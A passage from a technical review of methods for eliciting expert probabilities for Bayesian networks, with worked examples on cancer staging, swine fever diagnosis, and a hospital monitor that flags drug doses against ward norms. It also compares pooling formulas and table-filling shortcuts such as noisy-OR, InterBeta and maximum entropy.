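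For over a year, on and off, the researchers tried standard methods without success. They first asked the oncologists to estimate probabilities directly by marking them on a horizontal line labelled 0, 50 and 100. The questions were in mathematical notation, and the oncologists found it hard to tell what belonged on each side of the vertical bar that means "given". The oncologists also had to mark all the probabilities for one distribution on the same line, and they tended to space the marks evenly because it looked neat.

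Frequency wording expresses a probability as a count. The researchers asked the oncologists to imagine 100 patients with a particular kind of tumour and say how many could swallow only liquids. The disease is so rare in the Netherlands that the oncologists could not picture 100 such patients.

An interviewer can use bets to infer an expert's probability without asking for a number. The oncologists chose between two lotteries, each with a two-week holiday or a chocolate bar as the prize. In the first, they won the holiday if a patient's tumour was longer than 10 centimetres. In the second, they won it with probability p, which the interviewer varied until they had no preference between the lotteries. That value of p was their probability that the tumour was this long. The oncologists disliked the idea of winning a holiday because a patient was very ill, and the method was far too slow for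 thousands of questions.

Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, describes another bet, which replaces the second lottery with a sure sum. Suppose the lottery pays $10,000 if the tumour is long and $1 if it is not, and the expert is indifferent between playing it and taking $3,000. If p is the expert's probability that the tumour is long, then 3,000 = 10,000 × p + 1 × (1 − p), so p is 0.30. But a cautious expert with the same belief might settle for $2,000, which would give 0.20. A probability wheel avoids this problem. The interviewer adjusts the wheel's red section until the expert thinks the pointer is as likely to land on red as the tumour is to be long. This too takes a long time, and experts may realise that they are estimating how much of the wheel is red.

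The method that finally worked put a printed question in ordinary medical language beside a vertical scale. One question described a patient with a short tumour of a certain shape and asked how likely it was that the tumour had reached the muscle layer but gone no further. The scale was marked with both words and numbers: certain (100), probable (85), expected (75), fifty-fifty (50), uncertain (25), improbable (15) and impossible (0). The researchers had chosen the words and their positions through separate studies of how people use them. Questions about the same distribution lay side by side on the table, so the oncologists could answer the easiest first and divide the remaining probability among the others.

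The specialists answered 150 to 200 questions an hour, or 150 to 175 according to the longer report. The whole task took two months according to the earlier account, but the later one describes five interviews over fifteen months. Each two-hour interview took about ten hours to prepare and, according to the later account, two to five hours to process. Each hour with the specialists therefore required at least six hours of desk work from the researchers.

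The oncologists used the scale's words more when they were unsure and its numbers more as they gained practice. They took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, rather than 15%, because oncologists avoid the word "impossible" with patients. They could show what they meant by using the numbers.

The experts also began, unprompted, to describe one distribution by comparing it with another. They said that patients with ulcerating tumours were 10% worse off than patients with polypoid tumours of the same length. The researchers called this a trend and took it to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth of invasion would move one level deeper. For example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for the four depths would become 0.36, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12.

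In a first test, the network's most probable stage matched the recorded stage in 94 of 155 patients (61%). The longer report gives a match in 85% of 185 patients. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the elicitation method, because mismatches can also come from errors in the graph or in the patient records, which the researchers knew to be biased and incomplete. No one obtained a second set of probabilities for the same network by another method. The study does show that two busy specialists can answer a thousand questions with this method, which they could not do with bets.

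Slower methods may not be more accurate. Renooij knew of no systematic comparison of the methods for Bayesian networks. She cites researchers who doubt that asking experts to bet gives better probabilities than having them quickly mark a scale.

### Running a session

Renooij divides the work into choosing and motivating the experts, training them, preparing the questions, recording the answers and checking them. A hospital could follow the same steps for its kidney norm.

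The best people to ask for probabilities are specialists who helped draw the graph, because they already know what "impaired" and "severe" mean in it. Experts often hesitate to give numbers because they fear that someone will check them against reality. Renooij advises interviewers to explain that an answer only has to represent the expert's own judgement. When the network will serve as a norm, the interviewer should also explain that the answers will determine which recommendations staff are warned about.

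Training starts with questions whose answers the interviewer can look up, such as how many of last year's patients on the ward had impaired kidneys. The specialist answers, sees the true figure and tries again. This reveals habits such as always answering too high, and it gives the specialist practice with the scale. The interviewer can also explain the common biases, though knowing about a bias only partly protects against it.

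The interviewer then asks about one small part of the graph at a time, keeping the definitions in view. Renooij recommends two interviewers and, following the elicitation researcher Roger Cooke, sessions of no more than an hour (the cancer interviews lasted two hours). Asking some questions in reverse can expose mistakes. A specialist who says they would accept the standard dose in 60 of 100 cases and object to it in 55 has misunderstood one of the questions or overestimated both numbers.

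One interviewer should write down any comments from the specialist that can't be recorded on the probability scale. If the specialist says "it depends on whether they're on dialysis", the graph probably lacks a variable. When the network will be used as a norm, the interviewer should also record whether each number came from a clause in the protocol, the custom of the ward or the specialist's own view.

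Some checks are simple arithmetic. If a specialist gives three possible doses probabilities of 60%, 40% and 20%, the total is 120%, and dividing each by 1.2 gives 50%, 33% and 17%. But if the specialist also said that the first probability could not be below 55%, it can fall by only 5 points, so the other two must fall by a combined 15 to bring the total to 100%.

Asking every question twice would take too long, so Renooij suggests showing the expert related distributions together and asking whether the differences between them look right. The interviewer can also enter cases into the network and show the expert the results. With the acceptability figures used earlier, the result for a standard dose given to a mildly ill patient without a kidney test was 0.896, just below a threshold of 0.9. A specialist who never gave that number directly can still say whether the monitor should flag such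 a patient.

### How biases show up in the answers

Availability is the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. A specialist who saw a patient harmed by a standard dose last month may overestimate how often that happens, and two specialists may give different probabilities only because they have seen different patients. Asking experts which cases they had in mind can reveal this. Similarly, PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that people assign higher probabilities to events for which they can tell a coherent story.

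Anchoring means starting from one number and adjusting too little. An expert's answers bunch around the first one, and a different first question would shift them all. The anchor may also be a figure in an old guideline or a colleague's remark.

Overconfident experts give probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%. For example, an expert who gives many events a probability of 95% is overconfident if only 80% of them happen. An interviewer can discover this only by comparing many answers with what happened.

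People also neglect how common something is. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read a description of a man drawn from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description gave no clue to his profession, yet the median answer was a 50% chance that he was an engineer. A specialist may make the same mistake when asked how likely a disease is given a symptom. Drawing arrows from diseases to symptoms helps, because the specialist then estimates separately how common the disease is and how likely the symptom is given the disease, and the network combines the estimates.

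Personal interests can also bias an expert's answer. A head of department asked how often the ward follows its protocol may give the rate the protocol requires rather than the actual rate.

How far these findings apply to specialists is uncertain, because many of the experiments tested students on general knowledge. Renooij reports the psychologist Ward Edwards's view that experts who know their subject, have practised estimating and can check their answers may do much better, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, while a specialist who says that a dose is acceptable gets no such feedback.

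### Wording the question for a norm

A small change in a question's wording can completely change the answer for a norm. The table uses the earlier figures for severely ill patients with impaired kidneys.

| Question about 100 such patients | Answer | Result with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the standard dose given? | 70 | pass |
| How often should it be? | 30 | flag |
| In how many of these cases would you accept it? | 60 | pass |

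The questions cover practice, the proper share of each dose, and acceptability. A network with a node for Acceptable needs the answer to the acceptability question. The interviewer should ask that question before the questions about practice, because a specialist who has just said "70" may anchor on that number.

The word "accept" needs a definition, because one doctor may accept any dose that is not dangerous and another only the dose they would have prescribed. A more concrete question is "Would you let this recommendation through without calling the prescriber?"

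The word "you" in a question to a specialist is also ambiguous, because it can mean the specialist or their group. Onnes follows philosophers who describe a norm as a principle that a particular group accepts, so a specialist's private preference may not be the norm. Asking "Would your department accept this?" gets closer to the norm, but the specialist is then reporting on colleagues, who may disagree with the answer.

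The interviewer also has to explain who counts as "such patients". A specialist may assume that a patient is otherwise healthy because the question mentions no other illness. In the network, a variable that the question doesn't mention is unknown, so the 100 patients should include the usual mix of ages and other conditions.

Frequency wording suits this question if such patients are common enough to imagine. It also allows the follow-up question "What is different about the 40 cases where you would object?" If the specialist answers that those patients are frail, frailty may belong in the graph. If the specialist says that all 100 cases are alike and the choice is a close one, the 60 reflects a lack of conviction, and a count of patients is the wrong format for that.

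The scale from the cancer study would need new words for norms. Its label at 75, "expected", means likely, but an expected dose can also be a required one. Phrases such as "usually acceptable" avoid the confusion, though researchers would have to study where people place them on the scale. Bets work badly for norms because no later event settles them. A scan can settle a bet on a tumour's length, but nothing that happens to the patient proves that a dose was acceptable.

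In an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, factual answers led to more violations than direct judgements did. This is a reason for the hospital to ask for judgements of acceptability, rather than ask only for facts and derive acceptability by a rule.

### One Dutch expert and 38 others

When one expert supplies all the probabilities for a network, its builders cannot tell whether another expert would have given the same numbers. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2012), in *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts*, had a chance to check this while building a network to detect classical swine fever, a contagious disease of pigs, from the signs a vet sees on a farm. A single Dutch expert had supplied all of its more than 1,100 probabilities, but the network was meant for use across Europe.

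The researchers used the scale with words and numbers to ask 38 vets and pig experts some of the same questions at meetings in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland. The table gives the six probabilities the researchers reported in detail. The first four concern tear marks from eye inflammation in pigs in the early stages of swine fever.

| Sign | Condition of the pig | Dutch expert | Range of the others | Mean of the others |
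|---|---|---|---|---|
| tear marks | swine fever only | 0.29 | 0.15–0.95 | 0.58 |
| tear marks | also a gut infection | 0.29 | 0.15–0.85 | 0.56 |
| tear marks | also a respiratory infection | 0.66 | 0.10–1.00 | 0.67 |
| tear marks | also both infections | 0.66 | 0.20–1.00 | 0.72 |
| snivelling | infected upper airway | 0.20 | 0.26–1.00 | 0.74 |
| snivelling | no such infection | 0.01 | 0.05–0.96 | 0.30 |

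The Dutch expert gave lower probabilities for snivelling than every other expert. The others also disagreed widely among themselves. For tear marks in pigs that had only swine fever, 18 of the 31 answers were above 0.5, 10 were below and 3 were exactly 0.5. If this probability had been used as a norm with a cut-off of 0.5, choosing a different expert could have reversed the verdict.

The experts agreed much better on which probabilities were higher. From general veterinary knowledge, the researchers expected tear marks to be least likely with swine fever only, more likely with a gut infection, more likely still with a respiratory infection, and most likely with both. Of the 29 experts who gave all four probabilities, 18 (62%) ranked them this way, although the questions were asked in a different order. For snivelling, 28 of 29 (97%) gave a higher probability for pigs with an infected airway.

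The 62% is the more impressive result, because four different numbers in random order would match the expected order only one time in 24, while two numbers would match half the time. But agreeing on an order is easier than agreeing on a number, and 11 of the 29 experts still gave a different order from the expected one.

Some of the disagreement over numbers probably came from the meetings. In one country, the experts' average probability of tear marks in a pig with only swine fever was 0.21, compared with 0.56 to 0.75 in the others. The experts there said their country did not have the disease. A native speaker who later listened to the recording also found problems in the spoken translation, and the experts may have estimated the probability of *no* tear marks. In *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, an earlier version of the paper, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues add that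 pigs may actually differ between countries because of housing, feed and health.

Anchoring could explain why the experts' ordering of the probabilities was reliable when their numbers were not. Each expert may have started from a different remembered experience and then adjusted in the right direction. Van der Gaag and colleagues therefore advise experts to agree on the order first, answer the questions in that order, and start from at least one reliable number if possible.

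For a norm, a case that the protocol clearly settles could be a reliable starting point. The specialists might rank the four kinds of patient by how acceptable a standard dose is, then mark where in the ranking they would begin to object. This would determine the verdict for every fully observed patient without precise probabilities, but the monitor would still need numerical probabilities when a test result is missing.

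### Combining several answers

Renooij cites research suggesting that about three experts is the best number, and describes two ways to use them. The experts can discuss the question until they agree, though a dominant expert may decide the answer. Alternatively, the interviewer can combine their separate answers with a formula, but then the experts learn nothing from each other.

Structured protocols, such as the Delphi method that BARD adapts, are designed to give the benefit of discussion without the pressure. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds an open discussion to Delphi's anonymous exchange. Each expert first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate in private. The group then compares the anonymous answers, clears up misunderstandings and shares evidence. Everyone answers again in private, and the facilitator averages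 the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree. Such a discussion might well have revealed the translation problem in the swine fever study.

The simplest formula for combining experts' probabilities is linear pooling, a weighted average. Suppose one kidney specialist gives the standard dose a probability of 0.10 for a severely ill patient with impaired kidneys, and another gives it 0.80. With equal weights, the pooled value is (0.10 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.45.

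Logarithmic pooling raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. With weights of one half, the product is √(0.10 × 0.80) = 0.283 for the standard dose and √(0.90 × 0.20) = 0.424 for the reduced dose. The pooled probability of the standard dose is 0.283 / (0.283 + 0.424) = 0.40.

The dynamic rule of Onnes and colleagues sets a cut-off of 0.5 for a norm with two possible doses, so with either formula the monitor flags a dose that one of the specialists readily accepts.

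Logarithmic pooling also lets any expert veto an option by giving it a probability of 0. If nine specialists give a dose a probability of 0.90 and one gives it 0, the pooled probability is 0, whereas linear pooling gives 0.81. A hospital might want this veto for dangerous drugs, but it should choose it deliberately.

In a network, the result also depends on when the experts' figures are averaged. Suppose two specialists agree that a dose is always acceptable with normal kidneys. One thinks that 10% of untested patients have impaired kidneys and that the dose is acceptable for 90% of those. The other gives 50% and 10%. For an untested patient, their figures imply probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55 that the dose is acceptable, which average 0.77. If the hospital averages the table entries first, it gets 30% and 50%, and the network returns 0.85. A monitor that flags doses below 0.8 would therefore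 flag this one under the first method but not the second.

### Weighting experts by their performance

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If these judgements are sound, the true answers should fall into the four resulting intervals in the proportions 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. With N seed questions, s for the observed proportions and p for the expected ones, the calibration score is

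P( χ² ≥ 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p) )

where χ² has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose that, on ten questions, one expert has 1, 4, 5 and 0 true answers in the four intervals and another has 2, 3, 3 and 2. The first scores about 0.68 and the second, whose ranges missed four answers out of ten, scores about 0.10. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and experts who score too low can get no weight at all.

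If the two kidney specialists had these scores and equally narrow ranges, their weights would be 0.87 and 0.13. The linear pool would be 0.71 if the specialist who accepted the standard dose was better calibrated, and 0.19 if the other specialist was. Their performance on the seed questions would therefore determine whether the monitor flags the dose.

That is reasonable when the experts disagree about a fact. *Supplementary material 2*, on designing elicitation experiments for health care decisions, points out that one question cannot show whether an expert's stated uncertainty is accurate, so researchers often use many. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* compares experts' beliefs with data on the quantity of interest. For estimates of how often a standard dose damages impaired kidneys, hospital records could provide both the seed questions and the comparison data.

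No record contains the true probability that a dose is acceptable, so there is no comparable way to check a norm. Being good at predicting kidney damage also does not give a specialist the authority to decide how much damage is worth risking.

One of the nearest substitutes is to ask experts about clear clauses in the protocol. This tests whether they know the protocol, but the hospital needs them mainly for cases that the protocol leaves open. Another is to ask each specialist what share of colleagues would accept a dose, and then poll the colleagues. This tests knowledge of the ward's customs, which could be useful if the norm is simply whatever the ward accepts. If the poll shows that the ward is split, however, even an accurate prediction of the split doesn't establish which side the monitor should take.

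### When disagreement means two norms

Before pooling the two specialists' probabilities of 0.10 and 0.80, the hospital should find out why they differ. An interviewer can ask both specialists how many of 100 such patients would suffer kidney damage from the standard dose. If one says 40 and the other says 5, they disagree about a fact and can compare their evidence. Pooling or performance weights make sense for any disagreement that remains.

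If both say 15, but only one thinks that risk is worth taking in severe illness, they are applying different norms. An average of 0.45 represents neither view, and interviewing twenty more specialists would only show how many hold each view. The advice to use about three experts also no longer applies, because the hospital needs someone from every group whose standards count.

One remedy is to add a context variable for the site or school of practice. If the cautious specialist's estimate reflects practice on ward A and the other's reflects practice on ward B, the table can hold 0.10 for A and 0.80 for B. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor flags the standard dose on A and passes it on B. The table for Acceptable grows from eight numbers to sixteen, although many rows will be the same for both wards. The monitor also needs the ward as an input. If the ward is unknown and both are equally likely,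 the network returns 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45. This is the linear pool, which amounts to treating the specialists' difference as an unobserved variable. A context variable also makes the difference part of the norm, so a patient who moves between wards may get a warning on one and none on the other.

Separate networks suit groups that differ in how they reason as well as in the limits they set. Averaging the tables of two graphs as different as Hampson's and van Leeuwen's would be meaningless. The hospital could run both networks on every recommendation and show staff which of them flags it. It could instead warn staff only when both networks flag a recommendation, or when either does, which protects against more risks but produces more warnings. With separate networks, every change in shared medical knowledge has to be made in both.

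The hospital can also let an authority, such as its drug safety committee, decide. This fits the framework well, since Onnes leaves the choice of expectations to people outside the monitor. Letting an authority decide is the only suitable remedy when a law or a shared drug supply requires one policy for everyone. The committee should see the two original numbers and the reasons for them, because 0.45 would hide the dispute it has to settle. The committee may still choose a standard that one ward considers wrong, and staff there may start to ignore the warnings.

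Nobody appears to have compared these remedies in a working monitor. A context variable is probably the best choice when both practices are defensible and the record reliably shows which one applies. For a dose that could cause lasting harm, having the committee decide seems safer, because the risk to a patient's kidneys does not depend on the ward.

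## Filling large probability tables from few answers

The dose table has only four rows, but a norm with realistic detail needs many more. Each row needs one number fewer than the output has values, because the probabilities in a row sum to 1. The table for an output with three values and four three-valued parents has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rows and needs 81 × 2 = 162 numbers. A fifth three-valued parent raises the total to 486. If the norm instead has the original four parents and a separate yes-or-no node for acceptability, that node has the output and those four parents as its own parents, so its table has 243 rows with one number each.

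The Dutch cancer specialists answered at least 150 questions an hour, so one expert could fill a table of 162 numbers in about an hour. Groups that follow a formal protocol are much slower, and they may simplify the variables to save time. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes a study of pollinating insects in which ten experts used the IDEA protocol. The organisers had planned more values for the parent variables but cut them to two so that the experts could finish in time. Cutting values can remove distinctions that a norm needs.

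The alternative is to ask the experts a few questions about the table and calculate the remaining entries with a formula. The formulas below come from networks that describe facts, and nobody appears to have tested any of them on a norm.

### Combining independent reasons

The noisy-OR formula suits a yes-or-no effect with several yes-or-no causes. For each cause, the expert estimates the link, the probability that the cause produces the effect by itself. The formula assumes that the causes act independently, so the effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Modellers often add a leak, the probability that something outside the network produces the effect.

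In a norm, the effect could be "the standard dose is unacceptable", and the causes could be reasons for objecting to it. Suppose the link is 0.6 for impaired kidneys and 0.5 for an interacting drug, and the leak is 0.1. For a patient with both problems:

P(unacceptable) = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.18 = 0.82

With ten possible reasons, the experts supply 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

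Modellers can easily ask for the wrong number when eliciting a link probability. A specialist who imagines 100 patients with impaired kidneys and no interacting drug will also count objections that arise from unlisted reasons, so the right answer is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. Entering 0.64 as the link probability counts the leak twice. The modeller has to remove the leak first, which gives 1 − 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.6.

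The assumption of independence can also fail. In the chest-pain example, table B is almost a noisy-OR. Under noisy-OR, its other three rows imply a probability of 0.92 for pain in patients with both diseases, close to the table's 0.90. The same calculation for table A gives 0.54, but the table has 0.80 because the two diseases reinforce each other. Noisy-OR always satisfies the constraint for explaining away, so it fits only where the experts expect that pattern.

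Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which noisy-MAX, the version of noisy-OR for variables with more than two values, fitted up to half of the tables in two of three existing networks. Another study used noisy-OR with a leak in a network for detecting swine fever. This reduced the count by only about a quarter, from 470 numbers to 348.

### Scoring ordered values

Many variables in a norm have ordered values, such as mild, moderate and severe. The ranked nodes method places these values on a scale from 0 to 1. Experts give each parent a weight and choose a formula for combining the parents, such as a weighted average. *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2022) calls this formula the weight expression. Experts also state a variance, which expresses how uncertain the output remains once the parents are known.

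Suppose the risk from a standard dose (low, medium or high) depends on kidney damage, with a weight of 2, and on age, with a weight of 1. In a simplified version of the method, each of these parents has three values, placed at the middle of each third of the scale (1/6, 1/2 and 5/6). A patient with severe kidney damage in the youngest age group scores (2 × 5/6 + 1 × 1/6) / 3 = 0.61. The computer centres a bell curve on 0.61, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and uses the share of the area over each third as the probability of that risk level. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the probabilities are about 0.08 for low risk, 0.54 for medium and 0.37 for high. A table with four such parents would have 81 rows but need only four weights, a variance and a choice of formula.

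Few doctors know what variance matches their beliefs. Blomaard and colleagues regard finding the weights and variance by trial and error as one of the method's main flaws. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) describes an earlier remedy by Laitila and Virtanen, who ask experts for the most likely output in several scenarios and calculate the weights from the answers.

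Hassall, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating the elicitation of beliefs for use in Bayesian Belief modelling*, ask experts how important each parent is and whether it raises or lowers the output. Their software turns the answers into a weighted score between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no output, the score is the probability of the higher value. The experts then correct the draft table.

A norm would need those corrections. Unless someone changes the code, the worst combination of parents always gets a probability of 0, which a norm should reserve for prohibitions. With a three-valued output, the middle value always gets a probability of exactly 1/3. That is also the cut-off under the 1/r rule, so the middle value would pass for every patient unless a rounding error put its probability just below the cut-off.

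However, experts may not correct the draft tables. According to Barons and colleagues, Hassall's team found that users edited the drafts relatively little, mainly because they found the number of tables daunting or had no strong opinion. A table that looks finished also gives every expert the same values to anchor on.

### Interpolating between a few rows

Interpolation starts from complete rows, which are easier for a doctor to picture than a variance. In *Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks*, Wisse, van Gosliga and colleagues (2008) introduced EBBN, which fills the gaps between elicited rows with straight-line segments. It needs one row for each value of the output and one weight for each parent. For the 81-row table, that is three rows and four weights, or ten numbers.

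InterBeta needs only the best row, where every parent has its most favourable value, and the worst row. The software fits a beta distribution to each. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Every other row gets a weight W between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and its curve follows from

α = W × α(best) + (1 − W) × α(worst)

β = W × β(best) + (1 − W) × β(worst)

The software then divides the scale into as many equal parts as the output has values and takes the area over each part.

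Suppose the output is a patient's tolerance of a drug (poor, fair or good), with three yes-or-no parents of equal weight. InterBeta's default curves have α = 4 and β = 1 for the best row, and α = 1 and β = 4 for the worst. In the worst row, the probabilities of poor, fair and good tolerance are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. A patient with one favourable factor out of three has W = 1/3, so α = 2 and β = 3, and the probabilities are 0.41, 0.48 and 0.11.

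Experts can refine the result by weighting the parents, each value of each parent, or every row separately. If they weight only the parents, they can fill the 81-row table by giving two rows and four weights, a total of eight numbers instead of 162.

A specialist may never have seen a patient with every risk factor at once, and so may have to guess the probabilities in the worst row of the table. Blomaard and colleagues therefore propose ExtraBeta, which lets experts choose one good and one bad row from cases they know. In their tests, the method was more accurate when the two rows were further apart, and many pairs worked as well as the best and worst rows.

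### Splitting a table

A modeller can also split a large table by adding an intermediate variable that summarises some of the parents. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, call this divorcing the parents.

Suppose the four parents in the 81-row table are kidney function, liver function, severity of illness and frailty. The modeller could summarise kidney and liver function as "drug clearance" (how quickly the body removes the drug), and severity and frailty as "danger from the illness". If each summary has three values, three nine-row tables replace the original and need 54 numbers in total. The questions are also simpler, because each mentions two conditions instead of four. A kidney specialist and a liver specialist can fill in the clearance table without discussing the dose.

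The dose then depends on kidney function only through clearance. If the protocol bans a dose for patients with poor kidney function but allows it for patients with poor liver function and the same clearance, the split table cannot represent the difference. Drury and colleagues advise grouping the parents that interact most. For a norm, the protocol's categories are a good source of groups, since its writers already decided which facts belong together.

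### Maximum entropy

All the formulas so far impose a shape on the table. The principle of maximum entropy starts from whatever the experts have said, finds all the probabilities consistent with it, and chooses the least committed ones. For probabilities p1 to pn, the entropy is

H = −(p1 × ln p1 + … + pn × ln pn)

Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* says that the maximum entropy principle makes the probabilities as equal as the constraints allow.

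Suppose an expert says only that the first of three outputs has a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the other two. The maximum-entropy method assigns them 0.2 each, because an even split gives the highest entropy (0.95, compared with 0.90 for a split of 0.3 and 0.1). *Learning from both experts and data* (2019) notes that the maximum-entropy problem always has exactly one solution when the constraints are convex, as fixed values and upper or lower limits are.

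*Maximum Entropy-Based Quantification for Probability Elicitation in Bayesian Networks* (Onnes and Renooij, 2025) applies the principle to a whole network. Experts state their knowledge as constraints on probabilities, and the method finds a single set of probabilities that satisfies them without adding further assumptions. This is meant to reduce the subjective choices needed for a first version of the network, which the experts can then improve in further rounds. The paper illustrates the method with an example. The method fits Onnes and Renooij's earlier work on qualitative constraints, since experts who can only say that one probability is no higher than another can still get a working network.

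Even the least committed numbers can strongly affect what a monitor flags. In the three-output example, the 1/r rule that follows from the dynamic threshold of Onnes and colleagues has a cut-off of 0.33. It flags both outputs at 0.2, although the expert said nothing about either. This happens whenever the experts give one output more than 1/r and leave the rest open. A limit on a probability can cause the same problem. If a specialist says a dose is acceptable in at least 80% of cases, maximum entropy picks 0.80, the permitted value closest to 0.5. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 then flags the dose, even if the specialist would have said 0.95 when asked for a number.

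The result also depends on how the outputs are listed. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) makes this explicit by defining the method relative to a chosen set of outcomes and a measure over them. Suppose a standard dose has probability 0.6, and the method splits the remaining 0.4 evenly between a reduced dose and no dose. If the reduced dose is instead listed as separate morning and evening versions, three outputs share the 0.4, and the total probability of a reduced dose rises from 0.20 to 0.27 even though no expert has changed their estimate.

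Experts also have to supply constraints that relate the variables to each other. As *Learning from both experts and data* points out, if they give only the overall probability of each variable, the variables in the resulting model are independent. A hospital that entered only how often each dose is appropriate and how many patients have impaired kidneys would get a norm in which the appropriate dose does not depend on whether the patient's kidneys are impaired.

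### Comparisons with complete tables

Researchers need complete tables to test a shortcut against. Barons and colleagues had two sets, one from the ten pollinator experts and one from five experts on household food security in Australia. They gave InterBeta part of the information from each table, and the values it filled in agreed well with the experts' own. Blomaard and colleagues extended the comparison to 34 tables, including 16 from a network about polar bear survival, and added simulated ones.

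For each table, a computer searched for the inputs that let each method reproduce the table most closely, so the errors are best cases. No expert supplied any weights, and Blomaard and colleagues know of no structured protocol for eliciting them.

They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical rows, and averaged it over the rows. For a yes-or-no variable with a true probability of 0.9, an estimate of 0.8 gives a divergence of 0.04 and an estimate of 0.6 gives 0.23. They also counted how often the reconstructed row had the same most probable value as the original. The next table gives their results for the largest polar bear table, which concerns sea ice. Functional Interpolation, one of the methods compared, requires a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst values.

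| Method | Numbers elicited | Error | Same most probable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 0.23 | 70.8% |
| InterBeta, with parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76.4% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for every row | 78 | 0.03 | 81.9% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 56.9% |
| Functional Interpolation, beta version | 32 | 0.25 | 62.5% |

Blomaard and colleagues conclude that InterBeta with parent weights performs best, meaning that it offers the best balance between accuracy and effort. The ice table makes InterBeta look more accurate than the full results do. In those, the beta version of Functional Interpolation had a lower error in 13 of the 16 polar bear tables and in all seven food security tables. But Functional Interpolation requires the expert to fill in more rows, and the number doubles with every parent, reaching 16 with four parents.

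The parent weights are worth the small extra effort. In the food security study, household income mattered far more than the other two parents. InterBeta's error for the experts' equally weighted average was 0.18 without parent weights and 0.03 with them. In one polar bear table, adding the weights raised the share of rows whose most probable value was correct from 47% to 97%.

A table with a low average error can still lead a norm to the wrong verdict. InterBeta with parent weights had errors of about 0.02 or less in nearly all of the 11 pollinator tables, which have a yes-or-no output. But in three of the 11, it put one of the eight rows on the wrong side of 0.5, which changes that row's most probable value. A norm with a cut-off of 0.5 would give the wrong verdict for each of those rows.

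Drury and colleagues tested ways of simplifying a table's structure. They used the anxiety table from a cardiovascular network that other researchers had learned from 205,087 Spanish health records. Anxiety's parents are depression, hypertension, sex and sleep duration, so the table has 24 rows with one number each. A search again found the best possible version of each method. Dividing their published totals by 24 gives the average difference in probability per row.

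| Method | Numbers needed | Average difference per row |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one parent | 12 | 0.027 |
| One intermediate variable for two parents | 8 | 0.021 |
| One logical rule for all parents | 2 | 0.053 |
| A separate mechanism for each parent | 9 | 0.023 |
| Mechanisms shared between parents | 14 | 0.015 |

Noisy-OR belongs to the family with a separate mechanism for each parent, though the version tested here could combine the mechanisms by any logical rule. The review's text ranks this family above a single intermediate variable, but the intermediate variable does better in the figures and also needs fewer numbers. The probability of anxiety is often low, so a difference of two percentage points can be a large share of it.

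Experts would probably not have found these best versions. The best parent to drop was depression, which many doctors would have kept in a table about anxiety. The best intermediate variable was true for people who had hypertension and slept more than nine hours, a combination with no obvious meaning. The single logical rule could divide the 24 rows into two groups in over eight million ways. A search can try many of them if it already has the true table, which a hospital would not have.

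The single logical rule did worst, but it was tested on anxiety, which does not follow a protocol. Drury and colleagues recommend this method only for nearly deterministic systems, which may include written protocols. The rule could specify which patients should not get the standard dose. One probability would then give how often the dose is acceptable for those patients anyway, and another how often it is acceptable for all other patients.

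### Exceptions that reverse an effect

Noisy-OR cannot represent an exception to a rule that makes an objection less likely, because adding a cause never lowers the probability. Suppose a protective drug makes the standard dose safe for most patients with impaired kidneys, so that specialists would object to the dose in only 15% of these cases. Even if the modeller gives the protective drug the lowest possible link, 0, the probability of an objection stays at 0.64. The modeller can fix this by replacing the cause "impaired kidneys" with an intermediate variable, "impaired kidneys without protection". For a patient on the protective drug, that cause is absent, and the probability falls to the leak of 0.1.

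Interpolation works poorly when a parent's effect changes direction. Severe illness raises the acceptability of a standard dose from 0.05 to 0.60 for patients with impaired kidneys, but lowers the acceptability of a reduced dose from 0.92 to 0.30 for patients with normal kidneys. Whichever severity the modeller chooses as best will therefore be wrong for one of the doses. Hassall and colleagues let experts put a parent's values in any order, which helps if, say, a middling dose is better than a high or low one, but the order has to be the same for every patient.

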